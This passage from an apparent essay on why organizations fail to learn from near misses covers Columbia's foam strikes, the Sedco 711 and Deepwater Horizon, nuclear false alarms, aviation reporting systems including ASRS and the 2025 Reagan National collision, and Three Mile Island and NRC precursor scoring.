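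At the review before the next launch, the tank's managers argued that foam loss had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. They also said, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramps would not lose foam on the next flight. It had counted only flights since the previous known loss, and it had included the right-hand ramp, where nobody had ever seen any loss. The 99% probably came from one loss in 61 flights with two ramps each, which is 1 in 122, or 0.8%. The board later found that the left-hand ramp had lost foam on 6 of the 71 flights with clear images of it, or 8.5%, excluding Columbia's last launch. At that rate, there was roughly one chance in six that at least one of the next two flights would lose foam.

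Because the STS-112 foam loss had produced only an action, the rules did not require managers to discuss it before Columbia's launch, and the review documents do not mention it. On January 16, 2003, foam broke off Columbia's left ramp 81.7 seconds into the flight and breached the heat protection on the left wing, as Spaceflight Now reports. Managers declined requests for images of the wing in orbit. The shuttle broke up while returning on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. Steven Wallace, a member of the board, told reporters that NASA might have developed a "success-based optimism", according to The Washington Times (2003). The board concluded that managers had become conditioned over time not to see foam as a danger.

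The board also criticized NASA for forgetting its history. In 1988, mission control had asked the Atlantis crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, and managers did not ask the crew to look by other means or request pictures from outside.

The board's agreement with Vaughan is not fully independent, because she largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The documents about foam support her more strongly because they record, in the words of the people involved, each step by which NASA came to accept foam loss.

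### Deepwater Horizon and the Sedco 711

On December 23, 2009, the crew of the Sedco 711, a drilling rig working for Shell in the North Sea, was replacing the heavy drilling fluid in a well with seawater. The fluid's weight holds oil and gas down, so once seawater replaces it, the well depends on its other barriers. Gas entered the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig, and fluid sprayed across the deck. According to Fox News (2015), which drew on internal documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, workers ran for the lifeboats and explosive gas began to surround the rig. The crew regained control before anything ignited, and nobody was hurt.

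Transocean, which operated the rig, treated the event as a sign of vulnerability rather than a success. Its executives held conference calls with managers. *A near miss for the North Sea oil industry* (Feilden, 2010) describes an internal review that listed a series of errors and misjudgements that led to the event. In March 2010 the company also hired Lloyd's Register, a risk-management firm, to examine the safety culture of its North American operations after what Energy Voice, citing the New York Times, calls "a series of serious accidents and near hits".

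On April 20, 2010, the crew of another Transocean rig, the Deepwater Horizon, was replacing drilling fluid with seawater in BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Gas came up the riser and exploded, killing eleven people, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The presidential commission on the spill called the North Sea event an "eerily similar near miss" (quoted in OE Digital's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*). On both rigs, the crew had tested the well's remaining barrier and accepted the result before removing the fluid.

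The commission criticized Transocean for failing to pass on the lessons to the Deepwater Horizon's crew, gCaptain reports. It found that neither a slide presentation about the North Sea event nor an advisory for rigs in the North Sea had reached them. The Fox News account seems to contradict this, since it describes a 10-page memo of April 5 that warned the Gulf crew not to be complacent and to stay focused on controlling the well. Both accounts could be true if the memo gave a general warning without explaining the lesson from the North Sea, that a well can pass its pressure test and still let gas in later. If the memo did reach the crew, it came 103 days after the close call and 15 days before the explosion.

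Transocean later argued that the North Sea event was not relevant because that crew was completing a well, while the Gulf crew was finishing off an exploration well. The operations did differ, but the difference does not affect how the gas got in. It may also help explain why a lesson from one part of the company did not seem urgent in another.

The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can seal a well in an emergency, worked in the North Sea but failed in the Gulf. A manager who had taken the North Sea event as proof that this last barrier was reliable would have been badly wrong. BP had also missed lessons from its own operations. In 2012 the US Chemical Safety Board found that both BP and Transocean had experienced near misses that could have helped at Macondo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

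### False warnings of nuclear attack

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan collected false alarms from the US military's attack warning systems. On October 28, 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. A tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite came into view. Officers were certain that the report was false only after the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

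Seventeen years later, test data got into the live system again. On November 9, 1979, screens at several command posts showed a large Soviet attack, and the Air Force sent up fighters before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip twice produced false reports of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Sagan argued that military organizations tended to read such events as proof that their safeguards worked. Two senators who investigated the alarms, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, also concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly judged that the warnings were false.

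This defense has some force. Comparing warnings with the readings of independent sensors was a designed safeguard, and it worked as intended in 1979 and 1980. The Air Force also corrected one cause by moving its testing to a separate site. But the check in 1962 was to wait and see whether a city exploded, which nobody would choose as a safeguard and which would have been useless if commanders had had orders to respond before impact. The later false alarms came in peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt that the Soviet Union was attacking, so they are weaker evidence of what the same officers would do in a crisis, when an attack would seem plausible.

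Test data was repeatedly mistaken for real data, which suggests that earlier errors did not lead to enough improvement, even if the safeguards themselves were adequate. Defenders of the safeguards can reply that each later false alarm was also caught.

### What inquiries into disasters leave out

Inquiries explain how a particular disaster came about, but they are poor evidence of how often close calls lead to one. Investigators start from the disaster and search the records for warnings, which they will nearly always find in an organization that handles thousands of problems. Challenger's managers made a similar mistake on the eve of the launch when they compared only the damaged flights. To judge whether ignoring a warning leads to disaster, we also need the warnings that people ignored without harm and those they acted on.

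Feynman asked whether the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, would show the same weaknesses as the boosters if investigated as closely, and they did. Engineers had found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. The US aviation regulator would have counted a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken blade, and it described the cracks as a maintenance problem, as it later did with foam. NASA originally let a part run for half as long as test samples had survived, but managers relaxed the rule until blades could run for as long as it had taken one to crack. Yet no main engine destroyed a shuttle in the program's 135 missions. An organization can evidently depart further and further from its standards for years without a disaster, so the pattern that inquiries find is not enough to predict one.

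Engineers also corrected some engine faults in time. They studied the blade cracks, changed the shape of the blades, strengthened their surface and insulated them against sudden heat. The new blades had not cracked by the time Feynman wrote, and engineers had dealt with many other faults in the same way. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands, but 13 of those failures came in the first half of that time. Feynman still expected about one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about one in every 500 engine flights.

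NASA also heeded some later close calls. In 2002, a few months before it dismissed the STS-112 strike, it grounded the whole fleet after inspectors found small cracks in metal liners inside the fuel lines. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that the grounding delayed the exchange of space station crews, so managers were willing to accept delays for the sake of caution about some faults. In July 2005, on the first flight after Columbia, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank but missed the shuttle. According to BTW Media, NASA paused flights and redesigned the tank before flying again. That decision was easier than the one in 2002 because everyone now knew that foam could destroy a shuttle. Like the airlines that improved after fires but not after congested taxiways, NASA responded to a type of near miss already known to cause deaths.

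The record of warnings depends on which missions were photographed. Five of the seven known losses of ramp foam happened on Columbia, so the board at first suspected that NASA had overlooked an obvious trend. But cameras had captured the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions and on only 14 of Discovery's 30, and the board concluded that the pattern probably came from this difference in coverage. Coverage explains much of the pattern but perhaps not all of it. Columbia lost foam on 5 of 26 photographed missions and the other shuttles on 2 of about 47, though these numbers are too small to support a firmer conclusion.

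Hindsight also affects the board's judgements. The board called the STS-112 strike a "strong signal", but foam had been falling off on most flights for 21 years, and anyone who predicted a disaster after each strike would have been wrong more than a hundred times. Its other criticisms do not depend on knowing the outcome. The claim about an unchanged design was false when managers presented it, and the 99% estimate was miscalculated regardless of whether Columbia landed safely. Such criticisms are the most useful part of an inquiry, because they would apply equally to an organization that had avoided an accident.

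### Three ways to miss a warning

The cases combine three failures that need different remedies.

The simplest reason an organization fails to learn from a near miss is that nobody notices it. Foam fell from the bipod ramp on the space shuttle's external tank during flights in 1992 and 1994, but nobody at NASA saw the loss in the images until the investigation board ordered a search after the Columbia accident. The remedy is better instruments and people with the time to look at what they record.

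Noticing an event and being reassured by it is harder to correct than missing the event. Engineers measured O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch, and the managers who reviewed STS-112 had photographs of the missing foam. More data of the same kind would not have helped either group. Both needed a fixed standard and someone with the authority to insist on it, as in any case of normalization of deviance.

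The third failure is to understand a warning and not pass it on. Transocean drew sensible lessons from a near miss in the North Sea but did not get them to the crew that needed them. Similar failures preceded the crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974, after another airline's crew had survived the same misunderstanding, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which repeated the start of an event at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Before the 2025 collision in Washington, however, the reports had reached the regulator, so the failure there was closer to missing a pattern in them.

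Senior officials can misjudge a near miss when people below them leave out the warning. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. By the time it reached the top-level review, the analysis had been cut to one page that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature. The senior officials were reassured mainly because someone below them had left out the temperature finding. Teaching them to take near misses seriously would have had little effect on that decision.

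Passing all the information upwards is not enough either. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the full history of O-ring erosion. The Rogers Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But Thiokol and Marshall also told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters accepted that. To find out which failure occurred, an investigator therefore has to establish what each person had been told by each date and what conclusion came with it.

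## Near-miss reporting in aviation

On the morning of December 1, 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, while the aircraft was still about 44 miles away and descending through cloud. The crew took the clearance as permission to go down to 1,800 feet, although their chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 727-231*, the captain noticed the higher figure on the way down, but the crew concluded that it did not apply once the controller had cleared them. The controller assumed the crew were navigating for themselves and would stay clear of the ground. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

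Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots reported it through United's new anonymous safety reporting program, and the company warned its other pilots about the hazard. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) reports that the FAA also heard about the incident, whereas NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reports that the news was shared only within the company. Either way, no system existed to pass the warning to TWA's pilots.

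The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) praised United's program but regretted that the near miss had not led to "uninhibited reporting" and an investigation that could have spread the lesson. Its report, excerpted in *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, also says that the US Air Force and TWA itself had earlier warned the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no such misunderstanding, but the board did not accept this. It listed the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion, years after learning of it, as a contributing factor.

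A national reporting system could have spread United's warning but could not have made the FAA change the wording. The reform that followed the crash dealt mainly with spreading warnings.

### Why NASA runs the system

The FAA announced a confidential reporting program in May 1975, but a pilot who reported a mistake to the FAA would be confessing to the body that could suspend her licence. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the program. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which researches aviation and has no power over pilots, to collect and analyze the reports.

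The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating on April 15, 1976. The FAA funds it and grants reporters protection from penalties, while NASA sets its policy and runs it. The system is confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA's analysts initially know who sent each report.

### The path of one report

Suppose an airline captain mishears an instruction and descends 500 feet below her assigned altitude. The first officer notices, they climb back, and no other aircraft is near. The captain can report this to ASRS online or by post. ASRS also accepts reports from controllers, flight attendants, dispatchers, mechanics, drone operators and anyone else who knows of a safety concern.

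If a pilot files a report within 10 days of a mistake, or of the date when she learned or should have learned of it, the FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA has not found her in violation of a rule in the previous five years. Because the finding can stay on her record, she can in practice avoid a penalty this way only about once every five years, though she can file as many reports as she likes. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using her report as evidence against her.

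The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or events that reveal a lack of competence. Excluding accidents makes sense for a system meant to gather near misses, since investigators will learn about accidents anyway. The waiver reverses the incentive to conceal in Bakshi and Peura's model. It weakens deterrence somewhat, but its limits confine that loss to honest mistakes by people with a clean recent record.

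Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If the first officer has also filed, they combine the two accounts into one record. An analyst may telephone the captain to clear up details. NASA then sends back the top strip of the form, which carries her name and a date stamp, as proof that she reported in time. Staff remove all identifying details from the record and destroy the original. Nobody can question the captain again after that, so the analysts have to decide early what they need to know.

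Analysts classify every report broadly but select only some for detailed coding and entry into a public database. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, ASRS alerts whoever can correct it. It sends alert bulletins for urgent problems and "For Your Information" notices for less urgent ones, and NASA raises some of these problems in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. After a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. After another notice, an FAA office found that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for a holding pattern, and arranged a correction. Neither the airport nor the chart office was required to act, since ASRS has "no direct authority" to correct safety problems, according to NASA's briefing.

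### What 2.3 million reports can and can't show

The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and the total has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, of which 53% came from airline and air taxi pilots, 16% from general aviation pilots, 15% from flight attendants and 3% from controllers.

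The analysts have issued more than 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA, which runs ASRS, also credits it with a part in several larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. The effects of the alerts are easier to assess because some recipients reply with details of what they corrected.

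As with other voluntary reporting systems, changes in the number of ASRS reports are a poor measure of safety. The annual total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The FAA warns that some people have never heard of ASRS and others do not think their incident serious enough to report. Pilots also misjudge what happened, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements.

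### Reporting inside airlines, and pooling the results

Airlines run their own programs alongside ASRS. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their airline, and a committee from the company, the employees' union and the FAA reviews the reports and agrees on a response. The committee knows the airline's procedures and can take a problem directly to the managers who could change them, which NASA's analysts cannot do. Air traffic controllers have a similar program, ATSAP. People in both programs also report to ASRS, according to NASA slides (2021), so one event can appear in several databases, and adding their totals would overstate the number of events.

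Flight-data monitoring does not depend on people's willingness to report. Software searches the recordings of ordinary flights for deviations from normal, such as a landing approach that was too fast. It finds mistakes that the crew never noticed or preferred not to mention, so it partly solves the problem of concealment. However, a recording shows what the aircraft did but seldom why, so investigators also need the pilots' accounts.

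One airline may see a particular problem only once or twice a year. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program therefore pools reports and flight data from many operators. Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations Concept Note 1* (2022) describes similar pools in Europe and at the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body. The Foundation argues that pooling reveals patterns across companies and regions, and that a statistically insignificant event can sometimes reveal a hazard that nobody had considered. However, a pool is limited to the data its members submit and the problems its analysts decide to look for.

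### What pilots report and what investigators notice

In the 1980s the FAA began using computers to detect automatically when controllers had let aircraft come too close together. Michal Tamuz found in *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) that reporting to ASRS rose afterwards. The waiver of penalties may explain the rise, because people who expect the FAA to find out anyway have a lot to gain by filing. Those whose mistakes went unseen have little reason to file except to warn others.

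Tamuz later argued, in *Learning Disabilities for Regulators* (2001), that enforcing rules can hamper an agency's efforts to learn about danger. If so, a database with many reports of altitude mistakes and few of fatigue may partly reflect which events carry a penalty that a report can remove. The FAA accepts that some people report to reduce their culpability, but says this has become the exception as trust in ASRS has grown. An analyst could test that claim by comparing reports with flight recordings from the same airline, since recordings do not depend on anyone's motives.

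Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* (2014) draws on fieldwork among flight safety investigators at airlines, who received far more reports than they could examine closely and had to decide which ones mattered. They judged an event by how well the airline's defences had worked and how much protection had remained, and seldom tried to calculate how likely it had been to end in an accident. An event that looked harmless could still hold their attention if it did not fit their understanding of the operation, because it might point to something the airline did not know about how it operated.

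This habit would help with the benign-looking near misses that the airlines in the 2016 regression study did not learn from. Macrae's evidence shows how experienced investigators reason, but not how often they are right, because nobody can say which of the reports they set aside would have prevented an accident if pursued. The fieldwork does show that reports need skilled readers with time to think about them, and the 2025 collision in Washington is an example of what can happen when there are too few such readers.

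### Thousands of close encounters near Reagan National Airport

The Army helicopter and the regional jet, which PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines, collided about half a mile from the airport on the night of January 29, 2025. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path down the Potomac River. The jet was turning to land on runway 33, and its path crossed the river. A helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and closer if it flew further west. The helicopter was above the maximum, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

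The FAA told investigators that it had not designed the helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. Three Army pilots from the same battalion said they had assumed that the route altitudes kept them apart. Investigators interviewed four PSA pilots based at the airport, and two had not known that the routes existed. Crews relied on visual separation, in which a pilot tells the controller that he can see the other aircraft and will avoid it. The helicopter's instructor said this twice in the last two minutes, when several airplanes were approaching in the dark. The NTSB suspects that the controller was less alert to the conflict because visual separation had worked so many times before.

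*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, an analysis that Homendy (2026) gave to Congress as the NTSB's chair, lists several kinds of evidence of danger near the airport.

| Source | What it counts near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85, about 18 a year |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | Commands to climb or descend to avoid any other aircraft, within 10 nautical miles | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
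| Radar tracks | Airplanes and helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of each other | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Radar tracks | The same, within 1,000 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
| ARIA, the FAA's automatic risk-detection system | Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month |

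Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports 15,214 close encounters, 85 of them serious. The total is consistent with 390 a month over 39 months. The 85 pilot reports are a separate count that happens to be the same number.

The figures differ so much because they measure different things. Most of the 390 encounters a month were probably uneventful, between pilots who could see each other and were following the rules. The NTSB puts encounters within 500 feet at 5.6 a month, or about 67 a year. Even if every ASAP report concerned one of these, the reports would have covered only about a quarter of them.

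Those 39 months without a collision were weak evidence that visual separation worked, because even at a rate of nearly one collision a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of going that long without one. The airport's decades without such a collision were more reassuring, though the NTSB says that growing traffic and a changing mix of aircraft had strained the control tower and reduced safety over time.

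The board analyzed some of the radar data this way only after the accident, with hindsight. The 75-foot gap is stronger grounds for criticism because anyone with the helicopter chart and the approach path could have calculated it beforehand, without near-miss data. The tower's controllers had also identified the location years earlier.

### Collecting near misses and having to interpret them

*Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), published by ESReDA, a European association for safety and reliability research, divides learning into steps that run from reporting and analysis to corrective action and checks on whether the action worked. Learning fails if any step is missing. Several organizations had evidence of the danger near Reagan National, but none corrected it.

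| Who | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers in the tower's helicopter working group | Their own experience, including a near midair collision in 2013 | Proposed moving or removing part of Route 4 and marking danger areas on the chart |
| FAA quality reviewers | 874 automatic risk reports from June 2022 to May 2025 | Checked mainly whether anyone had broken a rule |
| ASIAS | Pilots' reports, proximity data and collision-avoidance data | Did not actively monitor the proximity data or the ground-based collision-avoidance data |
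| PSA Airlines | Its pilots' reports and some collision-avoidance data | Reviewed events, often months later, without access to the proximity data |
| The Army aviation brigade | No near-midair reports from its pilots and no flight-data monitoring | Did not know how common the encounters were |

The controllers saw a 2013 near miss as a sign that the system was vulnerable. A military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the area where the 2025 accident later happened, and the controllers' working group responded by proposing to move or remove that part of Route 4. It repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers gave little explanation of why the FAA did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying that hotspots apply to ground movement and did not fit the chart's specification.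 The group was informal and had no written mission, so it could not require anyone to respond to its interpretation of a near miss.

The FAA's reviewers were responsible for examining near misses, but they judged them by whether anyone had broken the rules. They classified none of the 874 automatic reports as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. An encounter under visual separation can be legal and still leave 75 feet between two aircraft. A reviewer looking for violations will find nothing wrong with it, while Macrae's investigators would have asked how much protection remained. The FAA manager responsible for safety in the region also said that reviewers could differ on what counted as a possible collision and did not normally search for voluntary reports about the same event.

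FAA rules already required the agency to examine the route in an annual review of helicopter charts, but it could not produce records of any such review for Washington. Until 2023, tower supervisors also had to log when and why they gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and airplanes. The NTSB concluded that supervisors became less likely to weigh the risk after the tower dropped this requirement. On the night of the collision, one controller was doing both jobs, although enough staff were on duty to separate them.

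The Army's problem started with a shortage of reports. Its pilots said they felt comfortable raising safety concerns, yet nobody in the brigade had filed a hazard report in the year before the accident. Pilots who do not fear punishment will still not file reports if they find them tedious or pointless, although the NTSB did not establish which reason applied here. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. Many helicopter crews may also not have known about their close calls, because when a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggers an alarm in an airliner, only the airliner's crew receives it. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had set off such alarms, which suggests that telling the people involved can be enough to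 prompt a correction.

The controllers filed 520 ATSAP reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023 and said they trusted the program, but some other FAA staff feared retaliation. One safety specialist would speak to investigators only after she retired. Fear may have suppressed some warnings, but it can't explain what happened with Route 4, because the controllers had stated their concern openly and repeatedly.

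The ASRS alerts had better results at Los Angeles and in the FAA's chart office. In both cases, NASA sent a specific problem to the office responsible for it, and the correction was easy to make. By contrast, moving Route 4 would have affected military and police flights, and an alternative to visual separation could have slowed arrivals at a crowded airport. Reporting systems are likely to work best on faults that one organization is responsible for and can easily fix. When several organizations share a hazard that is hard to remove, someone also needs the authority to make them decide. A rule that managers must give written answers to proposals to remove such hazards would at least have made the FAA record why it accepted the risk.

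NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives the probable cause as the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and data regularly or act on recommendations, and the system's overreliance on visual separation. It also lists errors by the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army as causes. The board recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, so that airports can be compared by the same measure. It also asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near miss while the data are still available, and called for an independent review of safety culture in the FAA's air traffic organization. A public database would let outsiders look for patterns the FAA misses, but it could go unused, as the ASIAS data did, unless the FAA assigns someone to monitor it and respond.

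The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on March 14, 2025, 44 days after the collision and about 12 years after the near miss that had prompted the controllers' proposal. Its later study of helicopter routes across the country did not cover Washington. The FAA said it had analyzed Washington separately, but the NTSB had not received that analysis by early 2026. In November 2026, *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026) reported that a National Academies examination had found hazardous gaps persisted around the airport. According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), one of them was an unresolved conflict over the altitude requirements for helicopter routes, and the tower's working group had proposed changes to route altitudes before the collision.

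## Near-miss reporting in nuclear power, compared with aviation

The nuclear industry had a parallel to the two approaches to Dulles, in which one crew escaped and another, unaware of the first incident, did not. On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at 9% of full power when a false signal cut the flow of water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor's cooling water grew hotter, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let off steam. The valve opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, traced the fault to a relay missing from the valve's control circuit.

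Pressure in the reactor fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to another NRC document. Emergency pumps were available to replace the escaping water, but the crew turned them off. They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. A high level there normally means the reactor has plenty of water. But the open valve was at the top of this tank, so water surged towards the leak and the level rose while the reactor was losing water. Operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, because they would lose the steam cushion that absorbs pressure changes. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, the shift supervisor, Derivan, says they turned off the pumps because "we were told to do it that way".

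About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, the crew closed a second valve behind it and stopped the leak. They had worked out what was wrong and corrected it, so there was some basis for seeing the event as a sign of resilience. But a reactor at 9% power produces little heat, so it can go without some of its water for longer than one at full power. The low power level was luck, since the crew had not chosen it with a stuck valve in mind.

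### Warnings that reached no other plant

Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Davis-Besse reactor and others like it, investigated the event, and so did the NRC. The NRC document listed it under valve malfunctions, a heading that directs attention to the faulty part and away from the pumps. Some engineers saw the larger problem. About five weeks after the event, Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, wrote a memo on "customer guidance" for the pumps and received a written reply. The memo is among the hearing exhibits of the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny.

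In February 1978, Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, sent its licensing manager a memo titled *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He wrote that operators had to keep the pumps at full flow until the water going in could remove heat as fast as the reactor produced it. If the same event had happened at full power, he wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. Dunn sent a second memo, and a colleague later raised the question with another manager.

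Two warnings also came from outside the company. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes how an NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, analyzed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and his work reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what operators should do.

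The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, also a Babcock & Wilcox design, had close calls too. According to NRC records, its relief valve stuck open after an electrical fault on March 29, 1978, a day short of a year before the accident. In April, steam valves elsewhere in the plant failed to close properly after a shutdown. The Kemeny Commission found that an operator complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident that month, and that the utility made no corrections.

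On March 28, 1979, the relief valve stuck open again, this time for more than two hours. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. As the level in the pressurizer rose, they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

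Dunn had written his first memo 412 days before the Three Mile Island accident. Even allowing for hindsight, it described the mistake, its consequence and the remedy, an instruction that would have cost almost nothing to send. But nobody had the job of turning one engineer's concern into guidance for every plant with the same design.

### INPO and ratings that outsiders never see

In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another and share experience. They could instead have taken comfort from how little radiation escaped. About 500,000 times as much radioactive iodine stayed in the reactor's cooling circuit as left the plant, so the last barriers had mostly worked. Money may have influenced the utilities, since the Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86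 billion. They were also influenced by a shared fear that a second serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. They recognized that "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility", according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

INPO staff review events at member plants, decide which ones hold lessons for the others, and send out reports with recommendations. Teams that include experienced staff from other plants visit each site and check, among other things, whether it acted on those recommendations. This step failed in 1978. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place says plants also send in data on equipment, power output and the number of events, and managers can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry on a shared platform. When reviewers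 find a large enough gap in performance, they write an "area for improvement" for the plant.

INPO gives each plant a confidential grade from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), treats this kind of pressure as self-regulation, and his publisher's summary calls its success surprising.

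INPO's ranking helps guard against false reassurance because some plant is always at the bottom, even in a year without accidents. The NRC's public categories separate plants much less. For 2025 it put 90 of the country's 95 operating reactors in the highest category and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. An executive who reads only that list may conclude that nearly all plants are doing equally well. But outsiders cannot check whether INPO's lower-ranked plants have more close calls, because the grades are secret.

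### How the regulator scores a near miss

While INPO relies on the judgement of peers, the NRC calculates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core. In 1978 a review group advised the NRC to analyze precursors, and the agency started the Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. The first main report, on events from 1969 to 1979, came out in 1982, according to the National Academies. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the program works now.

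1. The plant reports the event. Federal rules require its operator to send the NRC a report within 60 days of discovering certain problems, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown or a safety system that could not have done its job.
2. Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor, checks each report against fixed criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. About 85% of reports drop out here.
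3. An NRC analyst examines the rest. A simple calculation often shows that the risk was low. If the NRC's inspectors have already scored the same fault, the analyst can usually adopt their result.
4. For the remaining events, the analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant, which contains the combinations of failures that could damage the core, and changes it to match what happened. Equipment that failed in the event counts as failed, and everything else keeps its usual chance of failing. The analyst also estimates whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or found another way to cool the reactor.
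5. A second analyst and a manager review the result. If the event is a precursor, the plant has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

The form of the score depends on whether anything set off the safeguards. If there was an initiating event, such as a reactor trip (a sudden automatic or manual shutdown), the score is a conditional probability:

conditional core damage probability = P(core damage, given the initiating event and the failures that occurred)

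If a safety component was broken but nothing called on it, the score is the extra risk that built up while it was broken:

increase in core damage probability ≈ (accident rate with the fault − normal accident rate) × duration of the fault

An event is a precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000,000, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. For initiating events, the precursor threshold is either 1 in 1,000,000 or the score the plant would get if it permanently lost its normal means of removing heat, whichever is higher.

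This method does not treat a good outcome as proof of safety, because it credits each barrier that held with no more than its usual reliability. It also gives some credit to working barriers that were not needed. The airline investigators Macrae studied judged how much protection remained after an event, and the NRC's analysts quantified it.

### A relief valve that would not open

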